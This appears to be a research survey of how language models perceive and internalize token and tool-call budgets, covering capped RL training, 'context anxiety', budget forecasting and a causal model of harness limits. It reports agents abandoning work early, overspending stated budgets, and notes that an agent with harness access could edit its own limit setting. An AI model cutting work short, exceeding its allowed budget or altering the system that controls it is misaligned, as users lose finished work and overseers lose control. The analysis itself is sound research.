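The choice between the two proposed remedies depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should observe the remaining time. The agent in the example can then learn to wait and jump on the last step. A simulated one-legged robot, rewarded for travelling as far as possible, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. A running counter gives a language model the same kind of information.

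If the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, the agent should learn as though the episode would continue. Many algorithms estimate the value, v, of each state, meaning the future reward the agent can expect from there. They adjust this estimate towards a target:

- When the task itself ends, the target is r.
- In all other cases, including a timeout, the target is r + γ · v(next state).

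The constant γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The common mistake is to use the first target at a timeout, as if no reward could have followed. Pardo and colleagues call the correct treatment partial-episode bootstrapping. With it, the robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Developers usually cap the length of answers in training to save compute, even if the model will later run with a larger budget. Giving every unfinished answer a reward of 0 then wrongly treats the training cap as a limit the model will face in use. The remedy is to estimate the value of the partial answer at the cutoff, but GRPO can't do this directly because it compares attempts with one another and doesn't produce such estimates.

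### Accuracy and length after training

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on competition mathematics problems from DeepScaleR. They describe the models as having four to five billion active parameters. Qwen's training cap was 4k or 8k tokens, and the cap for the other two was 1k or 2k. The researchers ran each combination of model and cap with three random seeds, then tested the models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The table shows Qwen's accuracy at different test limits.

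| Qwen3.5-4B version | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 38.9% | 65.6% | 78.3% |
| Trained at 4k | 17.2% | 35.9% | 44.3% | 47.6% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Trained at 8k | 1.3% | 24.3% | 50.2% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |

At 4k, the 4k-trained model beats the base model by 34.8 points, partly because the base model has finished hardly any answers by then. At 64k, the 4k-trained model trails by 30.2 points. The 8k-trained model goes from leading by 42.4 points at its own cap to trailing by 24.6. All 18 runs across the three families showed this reversal, making it the best-replicated result in the study.

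The trained models also left most of the extra tokens unused. With a 64k limit, the base Qwen averaged 27.32k tokens, while the version trained with a 4k limit averaged 4.97k.

Training on a varied set of generated puzzles had a similar effect on AIME. Qwen trained on them with a 4k cap scored 31.1 points above its base model at 4k and 25.0 points below it at 64k. The loss was often small on other subjects. An internalized cap mainly saves money where extra reasoning adds little. The 8k-trained Qwen scored only 1.0 point below its base model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while its average answer fell from 38.3k tokens to 8.3k. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Nemotron scored slightly higher than its base model with plenty of tokens available.

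### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The researchers then varied Qwen's training one factor at a time. They kept the 8k cap for the reinforcement-learning variants and also tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The table gives the difference from the base model in percentage points.

| Training variant | At 8k | At 64k |
|---|---|---|
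| Standard GRPO | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Unfinished attempts ignored | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Forced answers at the cap | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Different length normalization | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak KL penalty | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Strong KL penalty | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short answers | −1.4 | +4.3 |
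| Fine-tuning on artificially cut answers | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Each variant had only one training run, and the margin of error on a single score was often around 10 points. Small differences, including the +4.3, therefore mean little.

**Data difficulty.** Before training, 24 per cent of Qwen's answers to the easy GSM8K problems ran past 8k tokens, compared with 79 per cent on DeepScaleR and 99 per cent on the hardest set. Training on the easy problems caused much less internalization, but the model also learned less from them. The hardest set caused no more internalization than DeepScaleR, possibly because many groups had no successful attempt to learn from.

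*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recommends a cap 1.5 to 2 times the expected number of tokens needed to reach a solution. It also argues that the ratio of the cap to this expected number grows during training. Under a fixed cap, the ratio can grow only if the model reaches solutions in fewer tokens, so its outputs should shorten somewhat.

**Unfinished attempts.** Forcing an answer when an attempt hit the cap had the largest effect. The software closed the reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer, so an attempt that had already worked out the solution could still earn its reward. This is close to partial-episode bootstrapping, with the forced answer as a rough estimate of the value of the reasoning so far. Forcing an answer nearly eliminated the deficit at 64k, but it also removed the incentive to finish on time, so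 the gain at 8k disappeared.

Ignoring unfinished attempts helped much less. This stops them from counting against long reasoning, but the model still learns only from answers that fit within the cap. Other studies report mixed results. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, ignoring unfinished attempts slowed the fall in answer length. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that it helped under an 8K limit but worsened results under a 32K limit.

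*DAPO* (2025) warns that penalizing long answers can punish sound reasoning merely for its length, and proposes a penalty that increases gradually near the limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested a version in which the penalty grew from 0 to −1 over the last 512 tokens, and found that it made the deficit at 64k slightly worse.

Standard GRPO averages its updates over the tokens in each answer, which strengthens the push towards short correct answers. Removing this bias made almost no difference. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour, worked better. A strong penalty preserved much of the accuracy at 64k tokens but lost nearly half the gain at 8k.

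The researchers separately fine-tuned Qwen on two sets of its own correct answers, all with at most 4k tokens of reasoning. In one set, the reasoning had ended naturally, while in the other, the software had cut longer reasoning at 4,096 tokens and prompted the model for an answer. Only the cut examples reduced accuracy at 64k tokens. This shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the effect and that training on short reasoning isn't enough to cause it.

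The two sets probably also differed in difficulty, though, since problems that Qwen solves within 4k tokens tend to be easier. The naturally short answers were examples of what the model already did, so they may have taught it little.

None of these variants kept both the full gain at the cap and the base model's accuracy at 64k. A fixed cap may not always have this drawback, however. *e3* (2025) reports that carefully increasing problem difficulty and token budget together can help models keep improving beyond their training budgets.

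Comparing scores at two limits can also reveal an internalized cap only if the base model does better at the higher limit. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on programming with a 4K limit. The model scored 19.3 per cent at both 4K and 8K after standard GRPO, but it had scored 16.1 per cent at both before training, so the equal scores don't show that it internalized the cap.

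### Three explanations

Training under a cap could produce short answers in at least three ways:

- **Stored cap.** The network represents something like B, compares it with a count of the tokens used, and wraps up when the two get close.
- **Position-tied stopping.** The model becomes more likely to stop around the positions where rewarded answers ended, without representing a limit.
- **Compressed style.** The model takes fewer or shorter steps and checks its work less, then stops when the solution is complete.

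These explanations can be true at the same time. For example, a model that represents its cap might plan a terse solution from the start. In their simplest forms, though, the explanations make different predictions.

| Evidence | Stored cap | Position-tied stopping | Compressed style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard problems | Bunch just below the cap | Bunch around a usual position | Get longer with difficulty |
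| Progress halfway to the cap | Like the base model | Like the base model | Ahead of the base model |
| Different subjects | Same upper limit | Same usual position | Different lengths |

The strongest evidence for a compressed style is that the 8k-trained Qwen reached correct answers early. It solved 24.3 per cent of AIME problems within 4k tokens, compared with 1.1 per cent for the base model. Zavidnyi and colleagues forced the base model to answer after 4k tokens of reasoning, in case it already knew the answers and was still checking them, but its accuracy rose only to 9.4 per cent. Guessing can't explain the remaining gap, because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so the trained model had got further with the same number of tokens.

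On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, forcing the base model to answer at 4k raised its accuracy from 4.0 to 60.3 per cent. The 4k-trained model scored 67.2 per cent, so most of the benefit of training here seems to come from answering sooner.

Answer lengths on AIME are also evidence against a precise stored cap. The next table shows the mean length at each family's largest test limit and the share of answers still running at the training cap and at twice the cap.

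| Model and training cap | Base mean length | Trained mean length | Past the cap | Past twice the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4k | 27.32k | 4.97k | 22% | 1% |
| Qwen, 8k | 27.32k | 6.22k | 33% | 0% |
| Gemma, 1k | 6.85k | 1.05k | 63% | 12% |
| Gemma, 2k | 6.85k | 1.90k | 14% | 0% |
| Nemotron, 1k | 6.11k | 1.01k | 44% | 6% |
| Nemotron, 2k | 6.11k | 1.97k | 37% | 6% |

A network that stores the cap and counts tokens accurately shouldn't exceed the cap so often, although one that counts poorly might. Doubling the cap nearly doubled the mean length for Gemma and Nemotron, which would fit a stopping point tied to the cap, but it added only a quarter for Qwen. The near-doubling may not be reliable, since the three Gemma runs at 2k had means ranging from 1.57k to 2.48k tokens. A compressed style could also produce it if training shortens the reasoning only as much as the cap requires.

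The differences in answer length between subjects fit a compressed style better than a fixed limit or a usual stopping position, either of which would have kept the lengths closer together. The 8k-trained Qwen averaged 4.6k tokens on GPQA Diamond, 6.2k on AIME and 8.3k on LiveCodeBench, and the base model's averages ranked in the same order. On LiveCodeBench, 44 per cent of the 8k-trained model's answers ran past 8k tokens and 15 per cent past 16k.

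### Making the model continue

If the model had only learned to stop too soon, preventing it from stopping might restore its accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the 4k-trained Qwen's final answer and the marker that ended its reasoning, added the word "Wait", and let it continue. They did this up to four times per problem, with a limit of 64k tokens. On AIME, the model wrote 2.58k more tokens on average, but its accuracy didn't change. Its accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

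They conclude that training both compressed the model's reasoning and taught it to stop early. The test is weaker than it seems, because the model still wrote far less than the base model's 27k tokens. It may also have stopped again soon after each "Wait", which would be consistent with any of the three explanations.

Forcing a model to continue might also fail because training it with end markers may make it worse at handling sequences longer than those it was trained on. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks on sequences of brackets, with or without an end marker. They then tested the networks on sequences ten times as long, without requiring them to decide where to stop. Networks trained with the marker closed 60 to 68 per cent of the brackets correctly, compared with 86 to 98 per cent for those trained without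 it.

The networks trained with the marker had organised their internal states by position, although closing brackets didn't require it, and this organisation broke down on sequences longer than those in training. If something similar happened in Qwen, it would reason badly when forced past its usual stopping point. But Qwen could already reason over much longer texts before its capped training, so the comparison is loose.

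### Hiding the total length

The best evidence that position or a count matters comes from an experiment that hid the total length from the model. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways, each allowing up to 24K tokens of reasoning. The ordinary version kept all the reasoning in the context. In the other version, called Delethink, the software reset the context whenever it reached 8K tokens, keeping little more than the problem and the last 4K tokens of reasoning. Delethink's 24K limit allowed an initial 8K chunk and four more chunks of 4K new tokens each.

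The ordinary and Delethink versions both earned a reward only for correct answers within the 24K-token limit. When later given more tokens, the ordinary version stopped improving at about 24K, while the Delethink version kept improving up to 128K. If the limit had only made the model's style more concise, both versions should have levelled off. But under Delethink, the context never held more than about 8K tokens of reasoning, so its length could not show that the total was close to 24K.

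Aghajohari and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the model, even before this training, reasoned for longer when its context was reset. They suggest that it seemed to perceive more room left and so ended its reasoning less often. But resets also remove old mistakes and dead ends from the context, and training with them teaches the model to write down what it will need later. A 24K limit may also compress reasoning much less than the 4K cap did for Qwen.

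A compressed style therefore explains most of the AIME results for Qwen, and position or a count may explain part of the levelling-off in longer reasoning. There is no direct evidence of a stored cap. Zavidnyi and colleagues say they can't tell from their behavioural measurements whether the model represents the cap explicitly or has shifted towards shorter answers that succeed.

Resetting the context of the 4k-trained Qwen before it reaches 4k tokens would help separate the explanations. If the model then reasons for much longer and recovers accuracy, its stopping point depends on position or a count. If it still finishes after about 5k tokens in total, it has learned a more concise style of reasoning. Researchers could look for a stored cap by giving the 4k-trained and 8k-trained versions the same partial answer and comparing their activations. A probe for progress alone wouldn't distinguish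 a limit from an expected length.

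## Experiments where the stated budget, the real budget and the model's estimate differ

A model that reads its budget from the context and a model that tracks it internally behave alike as long as the stated budget is correct. Researchers can tell them apart only when the stated budget differs from the real one.

Three hypothetical models each have a cap of 8,000 tokens. The prompt states the cap, and a counter reports how many tokens the model has used. The first model, a signal reader, uses the counter and keeps no count of its own. The second, an internal tracker, takes the cap from the prompt but counts its tokens in its activations. The third has an absorbed cap: it uses neither figure and stops at about the length that was rewarded in training. The table shows how each should respond when an experimenter changes one thing. An asterisk marks a prediction that apparently has no published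 test.

| Change | Signal reader | Internal tracker | Absorbed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the counter but keep the stated cap | Loses its pacing* | No change* | No change |
| State a false cap | Adapts to the false cap | Adapts to the false cap | No change* |
| Make the counter report false usage | Follows the counter* | Follows its own count* | No change* |
| Change the real cap but not the text | No change until the cutoff | No change until the cutoff | No change until the cutoff |
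| Add text to the context without using output tokens | No change if the counter covers only output* | Wraps up early if it counts the whole context* | Stops early if its stopping point depends on position* |

A false cap doesn't separate a signal reader from an internal tracker, because both take the cap from the prompt.

A false usage figure would separate them, because a model can in principle check that figure against its own text. Suppose a model has written 3,000 tokens and the counter reports 7,000. A signal reader should start to wrap up, while a tracker should carry on as if it had 5,000 tokens left. A real model might do something in between, such as taking a weighted average:

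estimated remaining = w · (remaining by the counter) + (1 − w) · (remaining by its own count)

Suppose the counter shows 1,000 tokens remaining, while an accurate internal count would give 5,000. If the model behaves as it does when a correct counter shows 2,000 remaining, then w is 0.75 and the model relies mostly on the counter. Small discrepancies would make a better test, since a model might discount a counter that suddenly jumps by 4,000 tokens.

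Changing the real cap without changing the text does not affect the probabilities the network computes before the software stops it, because the network receives the same tokens. Comparing a model that has learned a cap with the original model reveals the learned cap, because the original uses the extra tokens when the real cap is raised, as Zavidnyi and colleagues found.

A researcher could test which tokens a model counts by pasting 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text into the prompt, which fills more of the context but leaves the output budget unchanged. Aghajohari and colleagues did roughly the opposite by resetting the context during reasoning, and their model then reasoned for longer. Irrelevant text can distract a model, so a change in reasoning length alone wouldn't prove that the model had counted the added tokens.

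### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger window

Cognition came close to running such a test while adapting its coding agent, Devin, to a new Claude model. Its blog post *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) reports that as Sonnet 4.5 approached the end of its context window, it began to summarize its progress and hurry to finish. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left work incomplete while it still had plenty of room. Its estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to stop it from wrapping up early.

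Cognition then worked around the problem by enabling a test version of the model's 1M-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens. The model behaved normally and seemed to act as if it had more room than the cap allowed.

Cognition's account narrows down the possible explanations, but it consists of a developer's observations without published data. Cognition doesn't report the number of runs, how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early, or a comparison with and without the larger window.

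The simplest explanation is that the setting changed the total in Anthropic's usage messages from 200,000 tokens to a million. After using 150,000 tokens, Claude would then read that 850,000 remained instead of 50,000. Cognition doesn't say whether the total changed.

If Claude had learned in training to expect a 200,000-token window and ignored the stated total, it should still have hurried as it neared 200,000 tokens. The workaround is therefore evidence against a limit learned only in training. It doesn't show how Claude knew how many tokens it had used, because a model that tracked its usage internally would also hurry less if the prompt stated a larger total.

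The low estimates of remaining tokens are harder to explain. If Claude had copied the latest usage message, its estimate would have been correct at first and then slightly too high, because the message wouldn't include tokens written since. Claude may have subtracted tokens for work it expected to do, or Cognition's software and Anthropic's counter may have counted different tokens. Claude may also have made up the numbers. Their precision isn't evidence that Claude measured anything, since a language model can write "43,217" as easily as "about 40,000".

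An experiment could separate the effect of the stated total from any other effect of turning on the larger context window. Researchers would run the same tasks under a real limit of 200,000 tokens, with the larger window on or off, and in each case the usage messages would state a total of either 200,000 or a million. If Claude hurried only when the messages stated 200,000, the stated total would be the cause.

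### Worry about length without a stated budget

Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in six models. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so they knew how long a complete answer had to be. They set 270 problems with 2 to 12 disks and asked for every move on its own line. The prompt didn't mention a budget.

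Other language models then searched the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The study counts these statements as context anxiety, even if the model doesn't give up. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's failures that the researchers classified as giving up for this reason. The third column gives the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution multiplied by the study's estimates of tokens per move, which are about 25 for Claude models and 13 for the others.

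| Model | Output limit | Tokens for 12 disks | Failures blamed on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | 102,000 | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 102,000 | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60,000 | 53,000 | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 53,000 | 5.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 53,000 | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | 53,000 | 19.7% |

By Igbinedion and colleagues' own estimates, the 12-disk solution was too long for the Claude models and left DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 fewer than 7,000 tokens for reasoning, although they describe all the problems as well within the models' limits. The estimate for Claude must be too high in some cases, since Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 per cent of the 12-disk problems. Concern about length was still reasonable with 12 disks, but not with 10, because a 10-disk solution takes about 26,000 tokens for Claude and 13,000 for the others.

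Sonnet 4.5 gave up for this reason much less often than Sonnet 3.7, which was released before Claude models received usage messages. The puzzles involved no tool calls, so Sonnet 4.5 would have received no usage updates while it worked. The behavior in this study therefore probably came from expectations the models had learned in training, and may have little in common with what Cognition saw.

To explain the worry, Igbinedion and colleagues compared the models' estimates of token use with the true figures. The estimates were about 24 per cent too high for responses that voiced the worry and 19 per cent too low for those that didn't. The researchers conclude that models give up on solvable problems because they overestimate how many tokens a solution requires.

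The measurement doesn't establish this. After the model had finished, the researchers showed it the solution and asked it to count the tokens, excluding the reasoning. This tests how well a model counts existing text, but the explanation is about a forecast. Giving up could also cause the overestimate, because a model that gives up probably leaves a short answer, and a model that guesses close to some typical length will overcount short answers and undercount long ones.

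An error of 24 per cent is also too small to explain most of the anxiety. For DeepSeek-R1, a 10-disk solution takes about 13,300 tokens, and adding 24 per cent gives 16,500, little more than a quarter of its limit. The error matters only at 12 disks, where it raises the estimate from 53,000 tokens to 66,000, which is over the limit. On easier problems, the models more likely assumed a cap far below the real one, or judged that a list of a thousand moves was more than anyone would want to read. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because its instructions for detecting anxiety included statements that a full answer would be impractical.

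After adjustment for the model and the number of disks, responses that voiced the worry were 15 percentage points less accurate, and the correct ones were 54 per cent longer. Problems with the same number of disks are nearly identical, so differences in difficulty can't explain much of this. But a model that gets confused early might both express worry and fail, without the worry causing the failure.

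The labels are also noisy. When three people checked a sample of 50 traces, the automatic labels missed 20 per cent of the cases the people identified and wrongly flagged 21 per cent of the rest.

Training can reduce the worry. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on correct solutions whose reasoning didn't express it. They trained only on problems with even numbers of disks and tested the model on odd numbers. On 7-disk problems, the rate of detected worry fell from 63 to 34 per cent. A 7-disk solution takes only 127 moves, or about 1,700 tokens, so the model had been expressing worry about answers that easily fit.

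Accuracy on 5-disk problems rose from 77 to 83 per cent, which would be two more correct answers in a set of 30. A comparison model trained on all the correct solutions, including those that expressed worry, scored 47 per cent. Leaving out solutions that express worry therefore seems to matter more than the small gain over the original model suggests.

### Forecasts when the usage is known

Igbinedion and colleagues' models estimated the length of text that already existed. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues asked agents to forecast the cost of work still to come. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked on four kinds of task:

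- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to their targets
- questions that require several searches
- software repairs from SWE-bench
- a simulated warehouse business with limits on cost, time and storage

At each turn of a replayed run, the model output either a range for the resources still needed or a statement that success within the budget was impossible.

In the token-based tasks, the prompt listed the total limit and the tokens used in each completed turn, so the model was given B and could calculate u by adding up the list. It still had to forecast R. The study therefore tests forecasting rather than counting, and a model with no internal count could have done well.

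A range scored points only if it contained the true value of R:

score = 1 − (upper limit − lower limit) / R

If a task will take another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8 and a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 500 to 900 scores 0.

The most successful agent wasn't always the best forecaster. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 75.8 per cent, but its ranges contained the true value only 23.1 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded on 71.1 per cent of the questions.

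Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and the quality of the estimates, but they apply this figure to the ranges in one place and to judgements of feasibility in another. The figure is also imprecise because the warehouse task has no success rate, which leaves only 15 combinations of model and task. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

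The models' general optimism also made them slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Their forecasts changed mostly in the last fifth of the run. The forecasts were still useful. Stopping each run at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

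Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make forecasts for Sokoban. Fine-tuning on examples raised its accuracy at judging whether a run could succeed from 25.5 per cent to about 90 per cent. Forecasting how much compute a run would use was harder. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, at most 47 per cent of its predicted ranges contained the true value, up from 10.5 per cent.

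The 47 per cent figure applies only to Sokoban, although the paper's abstract presents it as a ceiling. The same model reached 57 per cent when trained on the search questions and 79 per cent for costs in the warehouse. Coverage also depends on how wide the ranges are. After fine-tuning on examples whose ranges extended 1,000 tokens on either side of the true value, the model gave ranges that contained the true value more than 90 per cent of the time, but ranges that wide are of little use when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens.

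The training also transferred poorly. Models kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score when tested on a task they had not trained on. They had probably learned how many tokens a particular kind of task usually takes, rather than how to predict their own token use in general.

### Why the biases point in different directions

Igbinedion and colleagues found overestimates and Lin and colleagues found underestimates, but the two groups measured different things. A model could overcount the tokens in a short answer it has just written and still underestimate by half how long a software repair will take.

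The overestimates in *Lost in Context* also occurred only in responses that expressed worry. Suppose 30 of 100 responses express worry and overestimate by 24 per cent, while the other 70 underestimate by 19 per cent. The average error is then −6 per cent, so averaging the two groups together would suggest mild optimism. Lin and colleagues averaged over all the ranges, including those from runs that were going badly.

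The comparison also left out some pessimistic forecasts. A model that expected to need a lot of compute could answer "impossible" instead of giving a high range, and that answer didn't count as an overestimate. This probably had only a small effect, because in successful runs the models wrongly answered "impossible" 2 to 7 per cent of the times they were asked.

The tasks also differ in how predictable they are. The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a formula, while an agent repairing software may run a test that fails and have to find out why. Such surprises usually add work, so a forecast based on the original plan will tend to be too low.

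Developers can't fix both cases with the same correction. Telling every agent that it has more room than it thinks might help one that is reluctant to write out 127 moves, but it would encourage another to keep working on a repair that is going to fail.

### Remaining tool calls, stated or calculated

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared budgets given as the number of tool calls remaining with budgets from which the model had to work out that number. In their main task, models answered 500 questions about people, places and other entities, and decided for each one whether to search the web. The models had a total budget of $10,000, and the researchers varied the price of a search.

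Both versions of the prompt gave the price, the total budget, the number of questions answered and the number of searches made. The explicit version also gave the number of searches remaining. In the implicit version, the model had to calculate it:

searches remaining = (10,000 − price × searches made) / price

At $100 per search, a model that has made 40 searches has $6,000 left, enough for 60 more.

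Most models exceeded the budget even in the explicit version, although they generally searched less when the price was higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its budget, followed by gpt-oss-120b. The software didn't block extra searches, so a model could overspend by searching when the prompt showed that none remained. Poor counting can't explain this, because the prompt gave the model the count. Lamb and colleagues' control model likewise didn't adjust its spending when given correct figures. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since it stated a budget but didn't tell the model to stay within it.

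In the implicit version, none of the models controlled how much of their budget they used. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor internal budget tracking, but the task didn't require tracking because the prompt supplied the number of searches made. The published example contains only the current question and these totals, with no record of earlier searches for the model to count. The model had to notice that a calculation was needed, do it correctly and act on the result, and it could have failed at any of these steps.

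The answer format may have made the calculation harder. The prompt for Gemma, one of the six open models, asks for the decision whether to search first and the reasoning last. A model that follows this order has to calculate how many searches remain in its activations before it writes anything. Letting the model write out the calculation first would show whether arithmetic was the obstacle.

Wu and colleagues also found that the models' activations contained information that their decisions didn't fully use. They trained probes to predict which questions a model couldn't answer well without a search, then used the probes to allocate a limited number of searches. With a budget of 200 searches, one version of Qwen3-30B scored 0.78 when the probe allocated them and 0.74 when the model received the first 200 it requested. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it could rank all the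 questions before allocating any searches, while the model had to decide on each question in turn.

A better test of tracking would keep all the earlier questions and searches in the context, state the price and the total budget, and leave out the number of searches made. The model would then have to count them from the transcript. Researchers could also state a false number of searches in some prompts. If the model followed the false number, it would be relying on what the prompt stated even though the transcript contained the evidence to correct it.

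## What a causal model of the substrate would require

A model can pace itself well under a budget without representing what happens when the budget runs out. Lamb and colleagues' agents learned to save steps because training penalized them for using too many, and they could have learned this without any information about why a limit existed or what enforced it. A causal model of the substrate would have to represent that software stops the run, which quantity the software measures, and what would have to change for the run to continue.

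### Observing a variable and setting it

A causal model describes a set of variables and which of them directly affect which others. To qualify as causal, it has to predict what happens to the other variables when someone reaches in from outside and sets one of them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use the standard notation for this, where do(X = x) means forcing the variable X to take the value x. If each variable v has direct causes pa(v), then:

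P(all variables) = product of P(v | pa(v)) over every variable

P(all variables | do(X = x)) = the same product without the term for X

Setting X removes the term for the probability of X given its causes and leaves the other terms unchanged. The second formula applies to outcomes in which X equals x, and all other outcomes have probability zero.

The table gives a small graph of this kind for a language model agent that works in a context window.

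| Variable | What directly affects it |
|---|---|
| Tokens written | the task, and the remaining figure if the model reads one |
| Context used | the prompt, tool results, tokens written, any summarizing |
| Cap | whoever runs the model |
| Truncation | context used, cap |
| Task result | tokens written, context used, truncation |
| Latency | tokens written, context used, hardware |
| Cost | tokens written, context used, price per token |
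| Remaining figure | context used, cap |

A causal graph can't contain loops, so the arrows here run forward in time. The budget figure at one moment affects the tokens the model writes next, and those tokens affect the next figure. Context used has its own arrow to the task result because reasoning gets worse as the context grows, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context rot. This can become a problem well before the window is full.

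Suppose an operator has logs of 1,000 runs. In 200 of them, the remaining token budget shown to the model fell below 10,000. The software cut off 60 of those runs and 8 of the other 800. A model trained on these logs could learn that low figures go with short answers and, 30 per cent of the time, with truncation.

Now the operator edits the counter so that it shows a low figure in every run. The contexts are no fuller than before, so the software should cut off about 68 runs in 1,000, as it did originally, or fewer if the false figure makes the model write less:

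P(truncation | figure is low) = 30%

P(truncation | do(figure is low)) = 7% at most

A model that has learned only the association will predict 30 per cent in both cases. A model that has learned the causal graph will get the second case right, because the amount of context used determines the figure, and changing the figure doesn't fill the window.

The graph also supports plans. Take an agent that has used 190,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window and needs another 15,000 for its answer.

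| Intervention | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Write the whole answer now | The software cuts it off after 10,000 tokens |
| Replace 150,000 tokens of old text with a 5,000-token summary, then write | The answer fits, with 140,000 tokens to spare |
| Edit the counter to show 100,000 remaining | The software still cuts the answer off after 10,000 tokens |
| Run the job in a million-token window | The answer fits, with 795,000 tokens to spare |

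These predictions hold only if the cap limits the context window. If the developer had instead capped each response at 10,000 output tokens, the response would still stop there even if the agent summarized old text. An agent could count its tokens accurately and still choose a useless remedy because it was wrong about what the cap applied to.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the constraint that the harness has to enforce in the context-window case:

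window ≥ system prompt + memory + tool definitions + history + space reserved for output

The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, and memory is text that the harness retrieves from storage. An agent that represents the fact that everything it reads and writes shares a limited context window can predict that opening a very long web page will leave less room for its answer, even though it has written almost nothing.

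### Five steps of increasing scope

Knowledge of a budget can cover more or less of this graph. The table sets out five steps, using the same agent.

| Step | What the model represents | What it can newly predict |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 190,000 tokens used | Which of two runs has gone on longer |
| Limit | 200,000 tokens allowed | How much room is left |
| Consequence | At the limit, software cuts off the answer | What an overrun will do to the result |
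| Source | The limit is the size of the context window | When the same limit will apply again |
| Levers | Summarizing or a larger window would make room | How to avoid the consequence |

A count of the tokens used doesn't reveal the token cap. Haiku could infer the line width from earlier lines, but a run reaches its cap at most once, so it contains no earlier examples from which to infer the cap.

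Knowing a limit isn't enough to predict what happens when a model exceeds it. With the same 8,000-token limit, the software might cut the model off, as a maximum on output does. It might also let the model continue, as it does under Anthropic's advisory task budgets, or pause the session until a developer raises the limit. In training, it might let the attempt finish but withhold the reward.

The model also has little opportunity to observe the consequence of truncation, because the network computes nothing more in a response after the software cuts it off. Reinforcement learning then makes similar attempts less likely, but the weight update contains no explanation of what went wrong. A harness can provide that explanation by telling the model in its next turn that the software cut off its previous answer.

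A model may expect to be cut off without representing what causes the limit. An answer that stops at 8,000 tokens looks the same whether the context window was full, the developer had set an output maximum, or a timer had run out. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing answers under different conditions. On slower hardware, for example, a timer will stop answers after fewer tokens, while an output maximum will stop them at the same token count.

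Finally, a model may know where a limit comes from without knowing what could change it. Some harnesses summarize the context on request and others don't. The agent may be able to save notes to a file before the window fills, or ask the user for a larger budget. With enough access to its own harness, it might be able to edit the setting. Knowing what could change a limit matters most for safety because the options include acting on the system that controls the model.

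Models can learn the steps out of order. A model that has been trained on programming documentation may be able to explain why servers truncate long responses and how a developer can prevent it, even if the model keeps no count of its own tokens. It has then learned the last three steps for language models in general, but can't apply them to its current run.

### The case for stated signals

A budget stated in context uses words that also appear in the model's pretraining data, the very large amounts of text used in the first stage of training. That text includes documentation, forum posts and price lists that discuss context windows, servers and charges per token. A line such as "165000 remaining" in a usage message shares its vocabulary with those documents. If the network connects the two, it gets much of the causal graph without trial and error. A number that exists only in the activations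 has no words linking it to those documents.

Stated budgets also vary from run to run, which helps a learner tell causes from coincidences. Aggarwal and Welleck drew the budget in each prompt at random, as did Lamb and colleagues, so it was unrelated to how hard the problem was. As in a randomized medical trial, any systematic difference between what earned a reward at 500 tokens and at 3,000 had to come from the budget.

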